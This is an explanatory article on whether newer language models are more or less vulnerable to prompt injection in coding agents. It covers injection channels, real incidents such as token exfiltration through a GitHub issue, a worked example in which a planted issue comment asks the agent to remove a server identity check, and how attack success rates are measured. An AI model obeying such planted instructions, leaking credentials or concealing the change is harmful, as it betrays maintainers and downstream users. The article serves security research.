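# Are newer AI models more or less vulnerable to prompt injection in coding agents?

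## How text in a repository can hijack a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that completes tasks like fixing a bug by repeatedly using tools to read, edit and run code. Much of the text it reads, such as bug reports, comments, documentation and the output of other programs, comes from people the user does not know. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this text that the user does not want the agent to follow. Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it against Bing's chat and against code-completion tools.

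Newer models are clearly better at fixing code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on real bugs from GitHub, the main host of open-source software, and the best model resolved 1.96 percent of them. In June 2026, R&D World listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 95.0 percent on a cleaned-up subset of the same benchmark. It is much less obvious whether newer models are also harder to hijack. A good repair agent has to identify the requirements in an issue written by a stranger and follow them faithfully, and an attacker relies on that same skill. But a more capable model may also be better at noticing that a request doesn't belong in the issue.

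### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the core loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other coding agents work in much the same way.

1. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the working directory and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to open a file or run a command.
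3. If the model has requested a tool call, the software executes it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another call.

One user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so a sentence from a bug report read near the start is still in the prompt many steps later. Codex keeps the full conversation until it approaches the model's length limit, then replaces it with a shorter representation.

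GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, sends system instructions, user messages and tool outputs from the VS Code editor in separate, labelled fields. The server then combines them into a single text for the model, with role tags marking the source of each part. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that each role also carries a level of authority. System instructions take priority over the user's, and the model is meant to treat a tool's output as information, not as instructions.

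The model learns this ranking in training, and nothing enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can pass a customer's input as a parameter that the database engine will never execute as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate this vulnerability. The post classes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning programs with privileges that someone with fewer privileges can steer.

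Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' internal activations to estimate which role a model attributes to a piece of text. The text's style affected the estimated role more than its tags did. Text that sounded like a user registered as user text even when it was labeled as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

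### Model, scaffold and generation

The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, permissions and checks. SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex and Claude Code are scaffolds, and the same model can behave differently in each. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found that the number of tools available to the model ranged from none to 37. Some scaffolds follow a fixed sequence of stages, while others search through a tree of candidate repairs. Rombaut also criticises earlier studies of agent behaviour for changing the model and the scaffold at the same time. One of them compared OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another scaffold running DeepSeek-V3, so it could not show which of the two changes produced a difference.

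The scaffold matters for security because it determines what a misled model can do. In tests that GitHub describes, an issue containing planted instructions led Copilot, running GPT-4o, to read an access token from a local file and send it to an outside website. The editor was supposed to ask for confirmation before contacting unfamiliar sites, but a faulty check of the address let this one through. The VS Code team fixed the editor and made it ask before opening any new address, which blocked the attack without making GPT-4o less susceptible to planted instructions. Such protections can be incomplete. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers the shell tool that Codex supplies but not tools that users connect from elsewhere.

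A model generation is one release in a developer's series. Sonnet 4, for example, is the generation after Sonnet 3.7. Models of different sizes can belong to the same generation. OpenAI sold GPT-5 in nano, mini and full sizes, and a difference in vulnerability between nano and full doesn't show whether GPT-5 improved on its predecessors.

In May 2025, Anthropic published figures on the share of injection attacks that each model withstood while operating a computer, both with and without additional safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces them on a blog.

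| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 74% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 71% | 89% |

Resistance fell by five points from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, the next generation. Opus 4, the higher tier of the new generation, scored two points higher than Sonnet 4. The safeguards made a much larger difference, raising every model's score by 14 to 18 points. These results come from one developer's own test of computer use in general, and results for software repair could differ.

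Even a test that swaps the model inside one scaffold may change more than the model. Codex, for example, ships with separate base instructions for particular models, so switching models can also change the prompt. An update to a commercial product may change the tools and permissions as well.

### Where outside text enters

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, catalogue the ways in which hostile text reaches a coding agent. In software repair the main channels are these:

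| Channel | Who can usually write to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text and comments | On a public repository, almost anyone with an account | At the start, as the description of the bug |
| Code comments, README and other documentation | Contributors, or whoever published the repository | While looking for the fault |
| Configuration and rules files | Contributors, or whoever published the repository | Often before any work begins |
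| Test files | Contributors | While reproducing the bug and checking the fix |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | In every prompt that offers the tool |
| Tool outputs | Whoever controls the web page, log or package behind them | After each tool call |
| Stored memory | Earlier sessions, including any that an attacker influenced | At the start of a later session |

Agents trust some channels more than others. A rules file gives the agent instructions, such as which coding style to follow, and Maloyan and Namiot describe agents that treat a rules file from a freshly copied repository as trusted configuration. Agents trust tool descriptions in a similar way. "Skills", packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do, increase the risk further because a harmless skill may fetch its instructions from somewhere else. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a survey of 142,836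 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions.

Issues are the easiest channel for a stranger to reach, and researchers have repeatedly shown that attacks through them work against real products. The Hacker News (2026) covered RoguePilot, a flaw found by the firm Orca Security, in which hidden instructions in a GitHub issue could take control of Copilot in Codespaces, GitHub's cloud workspace, and from there of the repository. Microsoft has since patched it. Levi reports in *GitLost* that an outsider could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and get GitHub's automated agent to hand over data from the organisation's private ones. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a similar weakness on Microsoft's development platform, where hidden text could steer an agent into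 sensitive data with the developer's own permissions. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed or whether a newer model would have resisted.

### One bug fix, three outcomes

Suppose someone maintains a small Python library that downloads exchange rates and converts prices. A user opens an issue reporting that the conversion crashes for any purchase dated 29 February. Below the report, a stranger writing like a helpful colleague asks that the fix also remove the code that verifies the identity of the server supplying the rates. Without that check, an attacker between the library and the server could feed false rates to everyone who installs the next version.

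The maintainer asks a coding agent to resolve the issue. At this point the prompt contains the scaffold's instructions, the tool descriptions and the maintainer's one-line request. The model requests the issue, and the scaffold fetches it and adds the report and the comment to the prompt together, as the output of one tool call. The injection enters the prompt at this step. The model then searches the code, finds the faulty date arithmetic, writes a test for 29 February, edits the file and runs the tests. It returns a patch, which is a list of changed lines, and a short message to the maintainer.

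There are three ways this can end:

- The agent ignores the comment. The patch corrects the date arithmetic, the message describes the correction, and the comment stays where it is for the next agent to read.
- The agent reports the comment. The patch is the same, but the message also warns the maintainer that someone in the thread asked for an unrelated change to a security check.
- The agent carries out the request alongside the fix. The crash is gone and so is the identity check. The maintainer, looking at a patch that does what it should, may merge it.

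The comment is a task-aligned injection, meaning that it looks like an ordinary part of the requested work. In a thread about leap years, a request for one more code change doesn't stand out the way a demand to upload the maintainer's passwords would. The rule that an agent should treat tool output as information and never as instructions is little help here, because the bug report is also tool output written by a stranger, and the maintainer does want the agent to act on it. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack on GitHub's tools that worked this way, presenting access to private files as a step towards fixing a bug.

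Confirmation prompts would probably not help here either, since editing the library's files is the agent's job. VS Code shows each edit and lets the user keep or undo it, but GitHub points out that the file on disk has already changed by then.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Simon Willison (2024) objected to the common use of "prompt injection" for any trick that makes a model misbehave, in definitions reposted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into a model. An attack is prompt injection only if it targets an application that joins trusted instructions to untrusted text. The user is the attacker in a typical jailbreak, such as coaxing a model into writing malware, but the victim in the exchange-rate example.

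Other authors define these terms differently. Maloyan and Namiot call an injection direct when the hostile instructions arrive through the agent's main input channel and indirect when they arrive in outside content. Ye and colleagues also count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role. The difference between jailbreaks and injections matters in practice for coding agents. A model can often refuse a jailbreak by judging the request itself, because instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever wants them. But a developer might legitimately ask an agent to remove a server check during testing. The request in the example is a problem because of who made it, and a model trained to refuse harmful content has not necessarily learned to check who made a request.

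### SWE-bench

Most measurements of how well agents repair software derive from SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests used to check its patch. The task counts as resolved if the patch applies and all the associated tests pass, both for the bug and for functions that already worked.

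In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by software engineers, and other groups have added versions for more programming languages and for bugs in visual interfaces (*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, 2026). The 2023 and 2026 scores quoted earlier are not directly comparable, because the task set changed and the 2023 models had no tools. A search program picked out some files, and the model wrote a patch from those.

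High scores have also become hard to interpret. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Every leading model tested could also recall details of some tasks or their solutions from training. OpenAI recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The CAIS dashboard, described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, at least runs every model in the same setup, so the scaffold can't explain differences between them.

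None of these repairs to the benchmark fixes its main limitation for studying injection. The tests check that the bug is gone and that older functions still work, but they weren't designed to detect an additional, unwanted edit. If no test covers the server check in the exchange-rate library, all three outcomes count as successes. A benchmark score such as Pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, can therefore rise from one generation to the next while the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, rises or falls.

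## How task success and attack success are measured

Researchers usually report task success and attack success as percentages. The attack figures are easy to misread because "attack success rate" (ASR) can mean at least five different things.

### Pass@k

A language model chooses its output partly at random, so the same agent can fix a bug on one run and fail on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way of estimating it. They run the model n times on each task, where n is at least k, and count the number of runs c that pass the tests. The estimate for one task is:

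pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. The fraction is therefore the probability that k runs picked at random all failed. Subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one passed.

When k is 1, the fraction becomes (n−c)/n and the whole expression reduces to c/n. Pass@1 is simply the share of runs that pass.

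Suppose an agent tries to fix a bug five times and succeeds twice. Its pass@1 is 2/5, or 40 percent. For pass@2, three of the ten possible pairs of runs contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10, or 70 percent.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that estimating pass@2 directly from the observed success rate is biased. For the 40 percent, that calculation is 1 − (1 − 0.4)², which gives 64 percent. Suppose an agent fixes a certain bug exactly half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 75 percent. If many researchers each ran it twice, their estimates would average 62.5 percent with this calculation and 75 percent with the formula above.

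Scores depend heavily on k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested an early code-writing model, also called Codex, that solved 28.8 percent of 164 short Python problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100. They point out that pass@k assumes someone already knows which sample will pass and picks it. A maintainer who asks an agent for a fix normally gets one patch, so pass@1 is the more realistic measure of repair. An attacker who can keep trying, however, needs to succeed only once.

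### One set of runs, five attack success rates

Suppose researchers take 20 bug reports, plant an instruction in each to add a security weakness, and run a coding agent five times on every report. That makes 100 runs, with these invented results:

| | Patch has the weakness | Patch doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 21 | 39 | 60 |
| Patch fails the tests | 9 | 31 | 40 |
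| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The 30 vulnerable patches are unevenly spread. For three of the reports, the agent adds the weakness in all five runs. For another three it does so in three runs, for six reports in a single run, and for the remaining eight never. Depending on the definition, the ASR is anywhere from 21 to 60 percent:

| Definition of ASR | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable patches that pass the tests, out of all runs | 21/100 | 21% |
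| Vulnerable patches, out of all runs | 30/100 | 30% |
| Vulnerable patches that pass the tests, out of all patches that pass | 21/60 | 35% |
| Chance of at least one vulnerable patch in three attempts at a report | 9.6/20 | 48% |
| Reports with at least one vulnerable patch in five runs | 12/20 | 60% |

The 48 percent comes from the pass@k formula, with c now counting vulnerable patches. For six of the 20 reports, one of the five runs produced the weakness, so three runs picked at random will include it 60 percent of the time. For another six, three or five runs produced it, so any three runs always include at least one vulnerable patch. The average over the 20 reports is (6 × 0.6 + 3 + 3)/20 = 0.48.

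Studies of repair agents differ in this way. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) counts every vulnerable patch in its ASR, whether or not the patch fixes the bug. It separately reports a "Correct ASR", the share of correct patches that are vulnerable. In the invented experiment, those figures would be 30 and 35 percent. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026) and *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) count a vulnerable patch as a success only if it also passes the tests, and they divide by all attacked runs. They would report 21 percent for the same runs.

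*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which contestants attacked 13 models. Only 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35 percent. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt, because contestants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successful attacks are 3.2 percent of all 271,588 attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions.

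*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes its main example of a misleading comparison from jailbreaking. An earlier study reported success rates of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival, and concluded that its method was more effective. But it sampled 392 responses to each harmful request with its own method and judged the most promising one, while it sampled only one response with the rival. Even a request that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to one of Meta's Llama 2 models 50 times each, 83 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response. In another group's comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88 percent on the same model, though with a different judge.

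### Why a better repairer can have a higher attack success rate

If a successful attack requires a patch that passes the tests, the ASR depends partly on how good the agent is at fixing bugs. Peng and colleagues make this explicit by splitting the rate into two factors:

ASR = (vulnerable correct patches) / (all attacked runs)

= (correct patches / all attacked runs) × (vulnerable correct patches / correct patches)

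= Pass@1 × share of correct patches that are vulnerable

The number of correct patches cancels out, so the equation holds by definition. In the invented experiment, it gives 60 percent × 35 percent = 21 percent.

If the next model generation fixes 80 percent of the bugs and 35 percent of its correct patches are still vulnerable, its ASR is 28 percent. That is a third higher than before, even though a correct patch is no more likely to contain the weakness. To keep the ASR at 21 percent, the vulnerable share would have to fall to about 26 percent. An agent that never fixes anything has an ASR of zero.

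The higher ASR reflects a real increase in risk, because the maintainer receives more insecure patches that pass the tests, and those are the most likely to be merged. But a higher ASR alone doesn't show that newer models are more susceptible to the attack. To show that, a study has to publish both factors.

Peng and colleagues tested each combination of model and scaffold only on bugs that it had already fixed without an injection, which reduces the influence of repair skill. But this gives each combination its own set of tasks, and a stronger model's set is probably longer and includes more difficult bugs. Since Peng and colleagues also found somewhat fewer vulnerable patches on harder tasks, the stronger model could look safer than it would on a shared set.

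### Repeated attempts

If each attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that succeeds in 0.5 percent of attempts has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 39 percent in 100 and 63 percent in 200. Over 1,000 attempts, at least one success is almost certain. Even a low ASR is therefore not very reassuring for an agent that reads thousands of issues written by strangers.

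Real attempts are not independent, however, partly because some attacks suit some tasks much better than others. If half of all attacks always work and the other half never do, the ASR is 50 percent after one attempt and after a thousand. The effect is milder in the invented experiment, where 30 percent of runs produce a vulnerable patch. The formula predicts that 83 percent of the reports will have at least one vulnerable patch in five runs, but only 60 percent do.

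*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated office and banking environments. The attacks had five different goals, such as running a malicious script or sending phishing emails. Their average success rate was 57 percent with one attempt and 80 percent with 25. If the attempts had been independent, 25 would have raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with 100, which is also below the 99 percent expected from independent attempts.

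In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns from failures and revises the attack to suit the particular model or defence, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. The strongest existing attack that CAISI tried in the simulated office worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically against this model, and the best one worked 81 percent of the time on tasks set aside for the final test. That result could not have been calculated from the original 11 percent. The formula overestimates the success of repeating the same attacks, and it may underestimate how often a persistent attacker can succeed by changing them.

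Peng and colleagues allow the attacker only one query, reasoning that a burst of similar issues would look suspicious to whoever monitors the repository.

### What zero successes can hide

Security tests of coding agents are often small because every run takes time and money. If an attack fails in all ten runs, the observed ASR is zero, but an attack that works 30 percent of the time would also fail ten times in a row in about 3 percent of experiments (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). A standard 95 percent confidence interval excludes a rate only when a result this extreme would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time if that were the true rate. For zero successes in ten runs, the interval is 0 to 31 percent.

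This calculation is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each possible count. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to rare harmful outputs and notes that the limits can jump when one more harmful output is found.

An attack may sometimes succeed even if it never did in a test. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), which addresses the same problem in surgery, recommends a rule for samples of more than 30. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. After 100 failed attacks, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 percent. VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. If those attempts were independent, the upper limit would be about 1.5 percent,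 but only for attacks like those in the test.

The usual margin of error, which relies on the normal distribution, doesn't work when no attacks succeed. Its width is then zero, which wrongly implies that even ten runs can prove an agent perfectly safe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found such intervals unreliable in small evaluations and recommends alternatives, including the Wilson interval. For zero successes in ten runs, the Wilson interval extends from 0 to 28 percent.

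Comparisons between model generations are even more fragile. Suppose three out of ten attacks succeed against an older agent and none out of ten succeed against its successor. If the two agents were equally vulnerable, chance alone would put all three successes on the older one about one time in ten. Repeated runs on the same few bugs help less than the same number of runs on different bugs, because the results still depend on which bugs the researchers picked.

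### Deciding whether an attack worked

Studies with the same denominator can still disagree about which patches are vulnerable. Peng and colleagues have a language model, Qwen3-Coder, judge each patch using a description of the weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of software weaknesses. Qwen3-Coder is also one of the four models they test. Their main attack success rate (ASR) counts only the weakness that the attacker asked for, while a relaxed version counts any of the four weaknesses in the study.

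Chen, He and colleagues counted a patch as vulnerable if a program that scans code for known dangerous patterns flagged it and other code called the vulnerable function. They also ran patches with inputs written to trigger the weakness. For a small agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77 percent of patches counted as vulnerable under the scan, but only 13 percent could be exploited with those inputs. They treat the lower figure as a minimum, since other inputs might have worked.

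The choice of weakness and the test used can together greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Peng and colleagues reported a success rate of up to 56.3 percent for their attack. When Chen, He and colleagues ran it as a baseline with a different weakness and their stricter test, no more than 8 percent of patches counted as vulnerable.

Mistakes by the judge can also create differences between models that don't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as:

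measured ASR = (true positive rate × true ASR) + (false positive rate × (1 − true ASR))

The true positive rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. In one example, two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. The measured ASR is 46 percent for the first system, where the judge misses more successful attacks, and 60 percent for the second, where it produces more false positives. False positives matter most when the true ASR is low. If a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of safe patches, a model that resisted every attack will have a measured ASR of 5 percent.

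It helps to run the same judge on patches from issues without an injection, because agents also introduce weaknesses on their own. Peng and colleagues found such weaknesses in a small share of correct patches.

### What the attack success rate leaves out

An attack can do harm even if the agent fails to fix the bug. Trad and colleagues therefore report an injection success rate, which counts every patch that contains and calls the planted code, as well as the ASR, which counts only those that also pass the tests. In the invented experiment, these would be 30 and 21 percent. Automated tests would catch the nine vulnerable patches that don't work, so the ASR is the better guide to what reaches users. But if the planted instruction tells the agent to leak a password while it works, the harm is done before anyone runs the tests, so the injection success rate is more relevant.

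Utility under attack is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes when its input contains an injection. Trad and colleagues measure it by comparing fix rates on the original and altered issues. If the fix rate collapses, the maintainer will at least notice that something is wrong. The fix rate can also rise, and Trad and colleagues suggest that the extra implementation detail in a malicious issue may help some models find the fix.

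The alert rate is the share of attacks that the agent reports to the user. In the exchange-rate example, an agent that ignores the comment and an agent that reports it both have an ASR of zero, but only the second agent alerts the maintainer, who can then delete the comment.

In the opposite case, concealment, the agent carries out the attack and doesn't mention it. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent also concealed it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether its final message hid it. If an agent removed a security check and then told the user, the attack would usually count as a failure. Their attack success rates are therefore lower than they would have been if the harmful action alone had been enough.

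An agent could resist every attack by refusing to work on anything that looks slightly unusual. The false positive rate here is the share of harmless tasks that the agent refuses or wrongly flags.

### CodeIPI, a test that combines these measures

*CodeIPI*, part of the UK government's Inspect Evals collection, scores resistance, task completion and detection in the same runs. It has 45 small bug-fixing tasks. Thirty-five contain an injection: ten in the issue text, ten in code comments, ten in the README and five in configuration files. The other ten are harmless. The attacks try to make the agent leak data, run a command or leave a lasting change in the project's files.

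The agent works in an isolated container without network access. To detect leaks, the designers place marker values (canaries) in files and settings and search the agent's output for them. Each planted command has its own marker, which appears in the record of tool calls if the agent runs the command. To detect lasting changes, the scorer compares hashes of all the files before and after the run. A language model judges whether the agent explicitly pointed out the injection.

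Inspect Evals published these results in April 2026, for agents with an extra instruction warning them about injections:

| Model | Injections resisted | Tasks completed | Resisted and completed | Injections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 100% | 75.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 100% | 91.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 73.3% | 62.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 0% |
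| GPT-4o mini | 85.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% | 0% |

The percentages for resistance and flagging refer to the 35 tasks with injections, and the other two columns to all 45 tasks.

Resistance needs to be read together with task completion. GPT-4o mini resisted as many injections as GPT-4o but finished far fewer tasks, so some of its apparent resistance may simply be a failure to get anything done. In the combined score, high task completion can make up for weak resistance. Sonnet 4 scored higher than GPT-4o because it completed every task, despite falling for more than twice as many injections.

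Both developers' newer models resisted more injections, and Inspect Evals concludes that they "improved dramatically", but the samples are small. The Wilson interval for resistance runs from about 52 to 81 percent for Sonnet 4 and from 74 to 95 percent for Sonnet 4.6, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than the observed 20 points. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is only four tasks.

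The results for individual channels are based on even fewer tasks. Between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, resistance rose from 40 to 90 percent for code comments and from 50 to 80 percent for issue text. It fell from 100 to 90 percent for README files and from 100 to 80 percent for configuration files, but each of those declines came from a single task.

When the models resisted an injection, they almost never flagged it. Sonnet 4.6 flagged one injection, and the other models flagged none. No model refused any of the ten harmless tasks, but with so few tasks, each model's true refusal rate could still be as high as 31 percent.

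The published scores may also overstate how well the models resist attacks. Fifteen of the 35 injections try to leak data, and the original check for leaks did not cover canaries in the messages that tools return, so it could have counted some successful attacks as resisted. Inspect Evals corrected the check five days after the results came out.

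## Why a more capable model could be easier or harder to hijack

An injection works only if the model accepts the planted instruction and then carries it out. Suppose a model accepts 60 percent of the injected instructions it reads and completes 30 percent of those. Its attack success rate (ASR) is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. If its successor accepts only 40 percent but completes 90 percent of those, its ASR is 36 percent, twice as high even though the newer model is harder to fool.

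More capable models are better at completing tasks, including an attacker's. It is less clear whether they accept more or fewer injected instructions. Studies of insecure patches have suggested that attackers benefit when models follow instructions more closely, but developers can also train a model to consider where an instruction came from.

### Early evidence that capable models are easier to attack

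The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 entries. One winning task tested prompt injection. In its 1,000 examples, the model sees a series of sentences, each followed by an exact or capitalised copy, and an instruction not to obey any commands in the sentences. The last sentence contains a command, for example to translate a word into Spanish. The correct response is to copy or capitalise that sentence like the others.

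The contest scored this task by loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation, so lower is better. The smallest models had a high loss because they couldn't do the copying task at all. Loss fell until models reached about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training, then rose with further training in every series. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models had learned to continue the pattern, while larger ones had begun to obey the injected commands. Among the large models, the highest losses came from series with extra training to follow instructions or to produce answers that people rate highly.

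This result is limited evidence about today's agents because the models had no tools and most were trained only to predict text. It also measures loss, which can rise sharply with little change in the attack success rate. If the probability of the correct continuation drops from 10 to 1 percent, the loss doubles, but the model would usually go wrong in both cases. On some of the contest's other tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered in the largest models, so McKenzie and colleagues warn that a trend among small models may reverse among larger ones.

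*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in agents that use tools. It has 97 user tasks in a simulated office, messaging service, travel agency and bank, and pairs them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. A program checks the final state of the environment to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Every model faced the same attack, a note in a tool's output asking the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's.

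| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 28.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 33.9% |

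The correlation between the two columns is about 0.73. Debenedetti and colleagues say this may be unsurprising, because a weak model often fails at the attacker's task even after accepting the injection. Strong models could also fail when the attacker's goal was difficult. One attack asked the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of these but never both.

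In the table, ASR rose across some successive releases, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o and from Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus is the exception. It completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded less than a quarter as often. It was also more capable than Claude 3 Sonnet, from the same generation, and less than half as vulnerable. Something other than capability must have made a large difference.

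The ranking might also depend on how the attacker phrased the note. Against GPT-4o, three other wordings each succeeded less than 6 percent of the time.

### What later tests found

Later comparisons of many models have not confirmed that vulnerability rises steadily with capability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses a large public attack competition, found a slight tendency for more capable models to be safer, but no consistent relationship. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times larger than GPT-4o and much better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues concluded from their competition with 13 models that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on command-line tasks and found a correlation of −0.28 between ASR and scores on MMLU-Pro,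 a test of knowledge and reasoning. With only 19 models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance.

AgentDojo's original attacks succeed much less often against some newer models. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that they succeeded in 10.4 percent of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1 percent against Claude Haiku 5.5. Another group measured 30.7 percent for the older GPT-4o mini, though in a different setup. These attacks have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train models against them or similar ones.

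Studies that group or rank models by size disagree even about the direction of the effect:

- *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort search results. Larger Gemma 3 models were generally more vulnerable. Qwen3 models followed a more irregular course, and one attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time against the smallest of them.
- *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used injections found on real web pages. They worked 4.2 percent of the time on small models and 1.2 percent on large ones.
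- *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on notices to pilots. The models ranged from 8 to 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Their ASRs all lay between 52.9 and 63.9 percent, with no trend by size.

In the web-page study, attacks rarely worked when models received pages as raw code, but in many cases the model had failed to produce a usable answer.

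### Training a model to rank instructions

Newer models could be harder to hijack because developers can train them specifically to resist injections. One approach is the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message roles that Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) gives OpenAI's current order as system, developer, user, tool.

They define the rule as a process of narrowing down the acceptable responses. The model starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from role i. At each step:

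Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

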